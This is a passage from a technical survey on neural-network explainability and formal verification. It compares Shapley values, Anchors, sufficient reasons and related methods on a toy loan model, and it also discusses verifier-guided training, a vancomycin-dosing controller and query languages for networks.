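| All three | 1 |

Debt comes first in two of the six orders and adds 0.073 each time. When it comes second, it adds 0.063 after savings and 0.016 after income. When it comes last, it adds nothing. Its average over the six orders is 0.037. Savings get 0.011 and income gets 0.409. The three values add up to 0.458, the difference between this applicant's certain approval and the average applicant's chance of approval.

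| Method | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Linear fit over all applicants | 1.6 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values of the decision | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The rows use different units, so scores can only be compared within a row. Even so, the methods give different results on whether debt matters at all and whether it matters more than savings. Each row is correct given the baseline, neighbourhood or distribution chosen for it, but a loan officer who sees only the scores won't know what was chosen.

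An importance score is also hard to refute, because no single applicant is a counterexample to "debt has an importance of 0.04". Someone who doubts the number has to repeat the calculation with the same assumptions, and for a large model this gives only another estimate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that exact Shapley values average over all 2ⁿ sets of n features and are NP-hard to compute in general.

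### Changed inputs and circuits

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets a different decision, such as "with an income of 0.37, the bank would have refused". Anyone who can run the network can check that the decision changes. Proving that no smaller change is enough requires a verifier, because the claim covers every smaller change. A contrastive explanation, unlike a counterfactual, names the features to change without giving their new values.

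People also ask why two similar cases got different answers. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define an explanation of the difference as two short reasons, one for each case, plus a context that both cases share. For example, the approved applicant and (1, 0, 1), whom the bank refuses, share the context of having the top income. Given that income, savings of 0.5 guarantee approval, while no savings and the maximum debt guarantee refusal. The definition selects the shortest such explanation and, among equally short ones, the one with the most shared context.

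Circuit analysis produces claims about the network's parts, such as that h₁ alone gives the approved applicant's score. Anyone with access to the network can check this claim for one input, but showing that it holds for a whole region of inputs requires a proof.

### Zero gradient, relevant debt

The gradient for debt is zero, yet {income, debt} is a sufficient reason for the approval. Both can be true because they concern different changes. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in debt while income and savings stay fixed. The sufficient reason means that the applicant's current income and debt guarantee approval at any level of savings, including none. With no savings, the decision depends on debt, and the bank would refuse the loan if the applicant also borrowed the maximum. A loan officer would therefore be giving bad advice by telling the applicant, based on the zero gradient,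 that debt doesn't matter.

The same caution applies to a bank that wants to show that its network ignores a protected feature such as sex. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes a feature that makes no difference anywhere from one that makes no difference near an input, and from one whose slope is zero exactly at the input. The first condition implies the other two, but neither of them implies the first. Integrated Gradients can give a score of zero to a feature that does make a difference, because positive and negative slopes along its path can cancel. To establish that the feature makes no difference anywhere, the bank has to prove the two-run rule for individual fairness.

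Sufficient reasons also leave out how much each feature matters. The Shapley values show that income has nearly all the influence on the decision, but the set {income, debt} does not show this.

### Anchors and the audits

Among the popular methods, Anchors produces the explanations most similar to sufficient reasons, in the form of high-precision rules. It estimates a rule's precision from sampled inputs. If the required precision were 95%, the rule "income = 1 implies approval" would pass.

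The rule has exceptions, such as (1, 0, 1). An officer could therefore tell one applicant "we approved you because your income is 1" while refusing another with the same income. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions such a case, where the same explanation fitted both an approved and a declined loan application.

A solver can search for exceptions to such rules. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) did this for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. For LIME and SHAP, it treated the features each method picked out as the precondition of a rule. The table shows the share of explanations for which the solver found an exception.

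| Data | Anchors | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in a US census | 80.5% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending scores) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 60.4% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 63.0% |

These figures are alarming only for someone who uses the explanations as guarantees. A rule failed if it had one exception anywhere in the input space, even if no real person had that combination of features. Anchors is designed to find rules with high precision, not perfect ones, and LIME and SHAP aren't designed to produce rules. Raskutti and colleagues argue that nobody should benchmark two methods against each other unless both target the same notion of relevance. By that standard, only the Anchors column is close to a fair test.

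It is fairer to judge Anchors by how many exceptions a rule has. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) translated networks with two-valued weights into logical formulas and used a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula. They then compared each rule's precision over the whole input space with the precision Anchors had reported, and found that the reported figure could be far too high. Anchors' rules can therefore fail to meet even its own standard, at least when the inputs that matter differ from the ones it sampled.

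### The case against Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang make a more basic objection to SHAP. Their target is the exact Shapley values, not the errors a tool makes in estimating them. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A feature that is in no sufficient reason for a decision is irrelevant to that decision.
2. A measure of importance should give irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant features some other score. It should certainly not rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.
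3. For some functions, exact Shapley values do all of these things wrong.
4. Shapley values can therefore mislead people about which features matter, and so can any tool that approximates them.

Once the features in any sufficient reason are fixed, an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the decision, which supports the definition of irrelevance. An irrelevant feature also appears in no contrastive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) add in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that it is never necessary to change an irrelevant feature in an adversarial example with a minimal set of changes.

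The loan network shows the mildest version of the problem. The bank refuses the applicant (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), and the only sufficient reason is the low income. Savings and debt are irrelevant because no change to them would get the application approved. Their Shapley values are still nonzero, at 0.008 and 0.035, but income's is −0.585, so the ranking is correct.

A function of two yes-or-no features is enough to get the ranking wrong. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use this one:

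| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees this output and fixing x₂ = 1 doesn't, so {x₁} is the only sufficient reason. The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ first raises the average by 0.25 and fixing it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Fixing x₂ first raises the average by 0.5 and fixing it second leaves it unchanged, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Shapley values therefore attribute the whole difference between the output and the average to x₂, the irrelevant feature, even though x₁ determines the output.

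Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous function with the same fault, so the fault isn't limited to tables with a few rows. Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common it is by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of them, some irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature has the largest value.

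In these percentages, a function counts as faulty even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. In the same data, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for about 10% of inputs and ranks first for under 0.2%. Huang and Marques-Silva found that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one somewhat more often in two published decision trees built for practical tasks, for 19.7% of inputs in a tree for diagnosing meningitis and 16.8% in one for judging whether fruit is ripe.

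### Importance and sufficiency

The natural defence of SHAP is that irrelevant features need not score zero, because importance and sufficiency may be different notions. In the two-feature function, x₂ changes the output a great deal when x₁ is 0 and is irrelevant only when x₁ is 1. Shapley values are designed to take the inputs where x₁ is 0 into account as well.

The axioms behind Shapley values allow this. The relevant axiom, as stated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), gives a feature a score of zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are. Changing x₂ sometimes does change the output, so its score of 0.25 breaks no axiom. The axioms also don't guarantee that a feature with a score of zero has no effect. Raskutti and colleagues, who don't take part in this dispute, explain that a feature's contributions can cancel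 out, as those of x₁ do.

Huang and Marques-Silva reject this defence. They point to a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko helped introduce Shapley values as explanations and promised that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. A reader would naturally take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained. They also challenge the defenders to say what the scores could mean if the feature that settles a decision gets zero and one that plays no part in it gets the largest score.

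In one of their own cases, the meningitis tree classifies a patient as ill. The patient's age and the area where they live are together enough to guarantee this, and so are age and the absence of vomiting. The patient has no petechiae, the small spots under the skin that can accompany the disease. This absence is not part of any sufficient reason, but its Shapley value, −0.143, is the second-largest in magnitude, while the absence of vomiting has only 0.045. The value is negative because, across all patients, having no petechiae makes the tree less likely to diagnose the disease. A doctor might want to know that a usual sign is missing, but the Shapley ranking would give the wrong answer to a doctor who asked what the diagnosis rests on.

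The defence therefore seems right that Shapley values correctly measure average effects. But the critics also seem right that they are unsafe for identifying which features settled a particular decision, which is how many people read a ranked list of features. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), which comes from outside the critics' group, likewise calls the interpretation of Shapley values as feature importance "ambiguous".

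### Repaired scores

The critics themselves have since moved from rejecting Shapley values to repairing them. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) began this work, and Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that Shapley values can stay if their use in explanations gets a new definition. The fault, on this view, lies in v(S), the average output. The replacement is

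v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the decision, and 0 otherwise.

A feature's score is now the share of orders of fixing features one at a time in which fixing that feature completes a sufficient set. For the approved loan applicant, income scores ⅔, while savings and debt score ⅙ each. In the two-feature function, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. The new scores are zero exactly for the irrelevant features. This is because fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out.

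*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also uses the Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power. This index gives equal weight to every set of other features, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order. The loan applicant's scores become ¾, ¼ and ¼. Choosing between the Shapley score of ⅔ for income and the Banzhaf score of ¾ is again a matter of convention, so although the repair removes one source of confusion, readers still need to know how a score was computed.

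The repair also requires more computation, because a verifier must check whether a set of features is sufficient each time v(S) is evaluated. Létoffé and colleagues describe a tool, nuSHAP, that samples random orders to reduce the number of checks. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, which is fast but severely weakens the guarantee. For example, if no other applicant in the sample has an income of exactly 1, the condition "every sampled applicant with this income gets the loan" holds automatically, and income counts as sufficient.

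Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, scoring agreement from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical rankings). Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on iris flowers to 0 on handwritten digits. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image and SHAP took 281. They take the low agreement as further evidence against SHAP. It shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but the rankings could also differ because each tool correctly measures a different quantity. On the digits, checking against a sample may also contribute to the disagreement, since few images share the exact values of many pixels.

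### Whether people can use rules

A sufficient reason passes tests of correctness that the other methods fail, but an explanation also has to help the people who use it. Critics fault SHAP for misleading people, so it is fair to ask for evidence of how logic-based explanations affect people too. That evidence is much weaker than the mathematical support for these explanations.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. They gave people sets of if-then rules about fictional aliens' meals and medicines. Participants worked out what the rules predicted, checked whether a given prediction was right, or said whether a change to the input would change the prediction. Longer rule sets took more time. Introducing new concepts, each defined by its own rule, slowed people down more, while repeating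 the same terms mattered less. These differences were mainly in time rather than errors. The results suggest that short rules in familiar words are easier to use than a sufficient reason with 500 pixels, or rules whose conditions refer to hidden units that need their own definitions.

It is easier to apply a rule you can see than to learn from rules how a model behaves. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers to new inputs. They collected over 2,100 responses from 32 trained participants, mostly undergraduates, on film reviews and on census data about income. In one version of the test, participants predicted the model's answers before and after studying explanations. In another, they predicted how the model would respond to a changed input. Of the five methods tested, LIME raised participants' accuracy on the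 census data by about 11 percentage points, and a method that compares the input with typical examples helped them predict the effect of changes. Anchors, the only one that gives plain if-then rules, produced no clear improvement. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

LIME had no guarantee and failed most of the 2019 audit, yet it helped people predict the model's output on tabular data. This counts somewhat against the view that rules are the natural form for an explanation. For new cases, knowing roughly which way every feature pushes the prediction may be more useful than an exact statement about a few features. An Anchors rule applies only to inputs that meet its precondition, and the sufficient reason {income, debt} for the loan applicant covers only people with exactly that income and debt.

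The evidence doesn't support relying on experts to find formal statements easier, though they may. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, specifications for a player in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities may change over time. Participants had to judge whether each specification would keep the player safe and let it win. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They tended to accept specifications, so they did better on valid ones and worse on faulty ones. Those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

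Better teaching hasn't yet solved this. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants work through the specifications actively and gave some of those participants feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither group differed statistically significantly from a group that had neither aid.

These specifications describe behaviour over time and are harder to read than "income at least 0.9 and debt at most 0.5 implies approval". None of the four studies tested sufficient reasons backed by a proof, so they can't show whether the proof improves people's decisions. They do show that people can find a formal statement unclear even when its meaning is exact. A bank that gives its loan officers proven rules should test whether the officers can apply them, as it would with any other explanation.

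### Choosing an explanation

The choice of explanation method depends first on the question and then on which methods are feasible for a model of that size. In the table, "any model" means any model the analyst can run, although larger models and more features require more computation.

| Method | Question answered | Guarantee | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How does a tiny change in each feature affect the score? | Exact at this input | One pass forwards and one back | Any model with accessible weights |
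| LIME | Which linear formula fits the network around this input? | None away from the samples | Many runs | Any model |
| SHAP | How much does each feature move the average output? | Usually an estimate | Many runs; exponentially many averages for exact values in general | Any model |
| Anchors | Which conditions nearly always lead to this answer? | High estimated precision on sampled inputs | Many runs | Any model |
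| Counterfactual | What change would reverse the decision? | The example is certain; that it is the smallest change needs proof | A search | Any model; small networks with proof |
| Circuit analysis | Which parts produce this behaviour? | Agreement on samples, or proof within a region | Many runs; minutes or more with proof | Language models; small networks with proof |
| Sufficient reason | Which features settle this decision? | No exceptions in the stated domain | Up to one verifier call per feature | About 17 million parameters, with many pixels undecided |
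| Repaired Shapley values | How often does each feature complete a sufficient set? | Zero only for irrelevant features, if the sufficiency checks and scores are exact | Many sufficiency checks | Any model against a sample; small networks with proof |

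## Using the same rule for training, verification and explanation

A bank that trains its network to follow a lending policy will also want to prove that the network obeys it, and may later quote the policy to explain a decision to an applicant. One written rule can serve all three purposes, but it provides a different level of assurance for each.

### Training on a verifier's counterexamples

When a verifier refutes a rule, it returns an input on which the network breaks the rule. Engineers can retrain the network on that input and run the verifier again, repeating until the verifier proves that the rule holds.

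Suppose the policy is to refuse any applicant with debt of at least 0.9 and income of at most 0.3, and the verifier first returns the applicant (0.3, 0.8, 0.9), who scores 0.3 and gets the loan. One training step of size 0.1 on the network's existing weights lowers this score to −0.03. The verifier then finds the applicant (0.3, 1, 0.9), who still scores 0.33. A training step on this applicant lowers the score to −0.05, and on its third run the verifier proves that the network satisfies the policy.

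The new network no longer satisfies the other rule, that everyone with an income of at least 0.9 and a debt of at most 0.5 should be approved. The original network satisfied it, and its lowest score among these applicants was 0.3, for (0.9, 0, 0.5). That applicant now scores −0.09, so the bank refuses the loan. Training on ordinary labelled applications at the same time should limit such damage, but the bank has to check the rule again to know whether it holds.

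The loop may never end, because each round of training can create new counterexamples. Each round also needs a full run of the verifier. Searching for counterexamples with gradients is much faster, but Flinkow and colleagues point out that it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. They plan to study certified training, which minimises an upper bound. If that bound reaches zero for a region of inputs, the rule holds for every input in that region.

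Training a network on a rule can make it possible to prove that the network satisfies the rule, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy. With the best logic in the 2026 comparison, Marabou proved robustness for 46% of MNIST test images, compared with none when the network was trained without the rule. In the traffic-sign experiment by Flinkow and colleagues, accuracy fell from 57% to 35% or less with each of the five logics.

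Constraints can also make a network easier to verify. One group in the seminar report by Belle and colleagues suggests using constraints to reduce a network's complexity or limit its nonlinear parts before verifying it.

### Why a low loss is not a proof

A loss measures violations only on the inputs tried during training. After the first step in the example, the penalty on the only training applicant was zero, but the network still did not satisfy the policy for every applicant. The average penalty can also be small even when one violation is serious. If one applicant in 10,000 exceeds the limit by 0.35 and the rest obey the policy, the average penalty is 0.000035.

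The softened rule may also differ from the exact one. The bank approves a score of exactly 0.25, so the policy requires a score strictly below that. In the differentiable logic DL2, the penalty for "at most 0.25" is zero at 0.25, so the network isn't penalised for a score that gets the applicant the loan. For a strict inequality, DL2 adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are equal, as Affeldt and colleagues explain. This penalises the violation, but a fixed amount has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Engineers can avoid the problem by training towards a lower limit, such as 0.24, and then proving that the network satisfies the exact policy.

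Translating a rule into a loss by hand can introduce further discrepancies. The specification language Vehicle reduces this risk by generating both the loss and the verifier's query.

### A drug-dosing controller

Vancomycert, a case study by Sirman and colleagues, uses one Vehicle specification for two proof tools. Its network calculates doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. It calculates a new dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs. The training data came from 50 simulated patients, treated for 24 days by a simple rule-based controller.

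The aim is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit L, however long the treatment lasts. No network verifier can prove this directly, because the number of doses is unlimited and the concentration follows exponential curves. Sirman and colleagues therefore derived a rule about a single dose. In their model, a dose D raises the concentration by at most kD, where k depends on how the patient's body absorbs and clears the drug. If the current concentration is c and the network chooses the dose D, the rule is

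0 ≤ c ≤ L ⇒ c + kD ≤ L.

They proved in Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq, that this rule is enough to keep the total drug level within L, provided doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next. At each new dose, the drug already in the blood is falling from c and the new dose adds at most L − c, so the total stays within L until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

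Marabou checks the rule for all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms and whose temperature and white blood cell count lie within set ranges. The Rocq proof holds for any suitable absorption and clearance rates, but Marabou must be given specific values, so a patient with different rates requires a new check.

Sirman and colleagues had to change the rule because Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. Searching for a counterexample means negating the rule, and the negation of "at most L" is "more than L", so they replaced "at most" with "less than". No controller can satisfy that version at c = L, because even a dose of zero leaves the concentration at L, so they applied it only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, the dose must be smaller than a tiny amount ε. They also had to require every dose to be above zero, and added a small constant to the network's output to ensure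 this. At c = L, any positive dose would break the original rule, so the guarantee depends on their counting doses below ε as zero.

Several other assumptions remain:

- Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the whole proof.
- The model treats the body as a single volume. The simulation adjusted this volume for age and weight, but the rule uses a fixed value because the adjustment would make it nonlinear.
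- The total in the theorem includes only the controller's own doses. It leaves out any drug in the blood before treatment, although the same argument should cover this if its concentration is already falling.

The rule also covers only overdoses. A controller that never gave vancomycin would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they wanted to demonstrate the method. Their paper also leaves out training on the rule, so the case study shows how to share a rule between proof tools but not whether training on it would have helped.

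### Turning explanations into requirements, and requirements into explanations

An analyst might extract the rule "income at least 0.9 and debt at most 0.5 implies approval" from the original loan network only to describe it. The bank can then check every later version of the network against the rule, a practice programmers call regression testing. The network trained on the verifier's counterexamples would fail on the input (0.9, 0, 0.5), and the bank would learn that training on one policy had changed decisions it meant to leave alone.

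Failing such a test shows only that the network has changed. The rule "income below 0.1 implies refusal" is also sound for the original network, which therefore denies loans to low-income people even if they have full savings and no debt. If the bank corrected this, the new network would fail the test because it had improved. If the bank had made the rule a requirement, it would retrain the network to repeat the mistake. Tools such as Prophecy can suggest requirements that nobody had thought of, but someone who understands lending has to decide which ones the bank wants.

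A proved requirement can also help explain a decision. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant (1, 0.5, 0.2) that everyone who meets the conditions of the income-and-debt rule gets a loan. But the rule doesn't explain the decision for the applicant (0.3, 1, 0), who gets a loan without meeting those conditions.

Some requirements explain even less about individual cases. Vancomycert's rule assures a patient that the next dose won't push the concentration above the limit, but doesn't explain why the network chose that dose instead of a smaller one.

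### One language for both kinds of question

A query language lets people state a question about a model without saying how to compute the answer. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, introduced FOIL for classifiers whose features are all yes or no. Its variables stand for cases in which some features may be unknown. Pos(x) is true when x is complete and the classifier accepts it, Full(x) when x has no unknown features, and x ⊆ y when y agrees with every known feature of x. Consider the formula

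for all z: y ⊆ z and Full(z) ⇒ Pos(z).

The formula is true when the classifier accepts everyone who shares y's known features. Arenas and colleagues give the example of a bank whose classifier has seven features, including whether the applicant is married and has children. If the bank wants to accept all married applicants without children, it puts those two features in y, and the formula is a requirement on the classifier. If y contains some features of one accepted applicant, the same formula is true when those features are sufficient for that decision.

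For networks with numerical inputs, Grohe, Steegmans and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, use first-order logic over the real numbers, with a symbol for the network's function. In this notation, a requirement and an explanation query for the loan network are:

- **Requirement:** for all x: debt(x) ≥ 0.9 and income(x) ≤ 0.3 ⇒ s(x) < 0.25
- **Explanation:** s(x) ≥ 0.25, and for all y: s(y) ≥ 0.25 ⇒ dist(x, p) ≤ dist(y, p)

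Here x and y range over possible applicants. The first query returns yes or no. The second returns every x that makes it true, which means the approved applicants closest to a refused applicant p. For p = (1, 0, 1), with distance measured by the largest change in any feature, the answer is about (1, 0.083, 0.917), so slightly more savings and slightly less debt would have secured the loan. The language can also express gradients, but Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* that it cannot express Shapley values.

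The 2024 paper also studies FO(SUM), a language similar to the database language SQL. Its queries can refer to a network's units and weights. For example, a query can return the connections that don't affect the score of (1, 0.5, 0.2). Removing the connection from debt to h₂ leaves the score at 1.5, but removing the one from savings to h₂ switches h₂ on, which lowers the score to 1.3.

The 2024 paper proves that, for a fixed depth and number of inputs, FO(SUM) can express every query in the linear part of the first language, including both loan queries. The weights of a ReLU network determine the finitely many regions in which it is linear. FO(SUM) can use these regions to express a rule about all applicants, even though it can't refer to arbitrary real numbers.

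### The cost of an answer

Some of these queries are hard to answer even for models that people consider easy to interpret. Checking whether a decision tree accepts anyone is easy, but Arenas and colleagues found a simple FOIL query that is intractable on decision trees. Queries that use only "there exists" are tractable on trees, but many useful explanations also need "for all".

For ReLU networks, even deciding whether the output is ever nonzero is NP-complete. Wurm's proof used networks with many inputs, and Grohe and colleagues prove that the result remains true with a single input. One input can be enough because each layer can fold the input's range again, so a deep network can have exponentially many linear pieces.

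The problem becomes much easier if the depth and the number of inputs are fixed. Grohe (2026) explains in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* that a computer can then answer any fixed FO(SUM) query in polynomial time and do much of the work in parallel. This helps with the loan network, which has three inputs and one hidden layer, but it helps little with images, because the time can still grow steeply with the number of inputs.

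### Training a network to explain itself briefly

Training a network to produce its own explanations also reduces the computation they require. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) gives a network a second output that scores each input feature from 0 to 1. The features that score at least 0.5 form the network's proposed explanation.

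During training, the network processes each input twice. The second time, the features proposed as the explanation keep their values and the others change. The others can be set to random values, to a fixed value such as zero, or to values chosen by an attack that tries to change the class. The loss penalises a wrong class on the first run, a different class on the second run than on the first, and a large explanation.

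The table shows results for training with attacks that could change each free pixel by up to 0.12. "Sufficient" is the share of explanations for which an attack failed to change the class. The Anchors results are for ordinary networks.

| Images | Pixels kept | Sufficient | Anchors: pixels kept | Anchors: sufficient | Change in network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | 9.0% | 97.5% | +0.15 points |
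| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | 20.9% | 86.5% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.5% | 80.9% | 20.3% | 88.9% | −4.7 points |

Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more when it includes attacks. Once the network is trained, producing an explanation takes a tiny fraction of a second, while Anchors takes about two minutes per ImageNet photograph. On two text tasks, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the explanations kept between 29% and 54% of the text.

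The MNIST explanations contain only about 11 of 784 pixels, partly because the other pixels can't change much. In a separate experiment that gave the other pixels random values, explanations of about five pixels preserved the class 99.1% of the time. A person couldn't recognise a digit from five pixels surrounded by noise, so such an explanation may describe the network well without giving a reason people would accept.

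These explanations are also unproven, since a failed attack doesn't rule out a counterexample. For a small network, a single verifier call per proposed set could show whether the set is sufficient, but not whether it is minimal.
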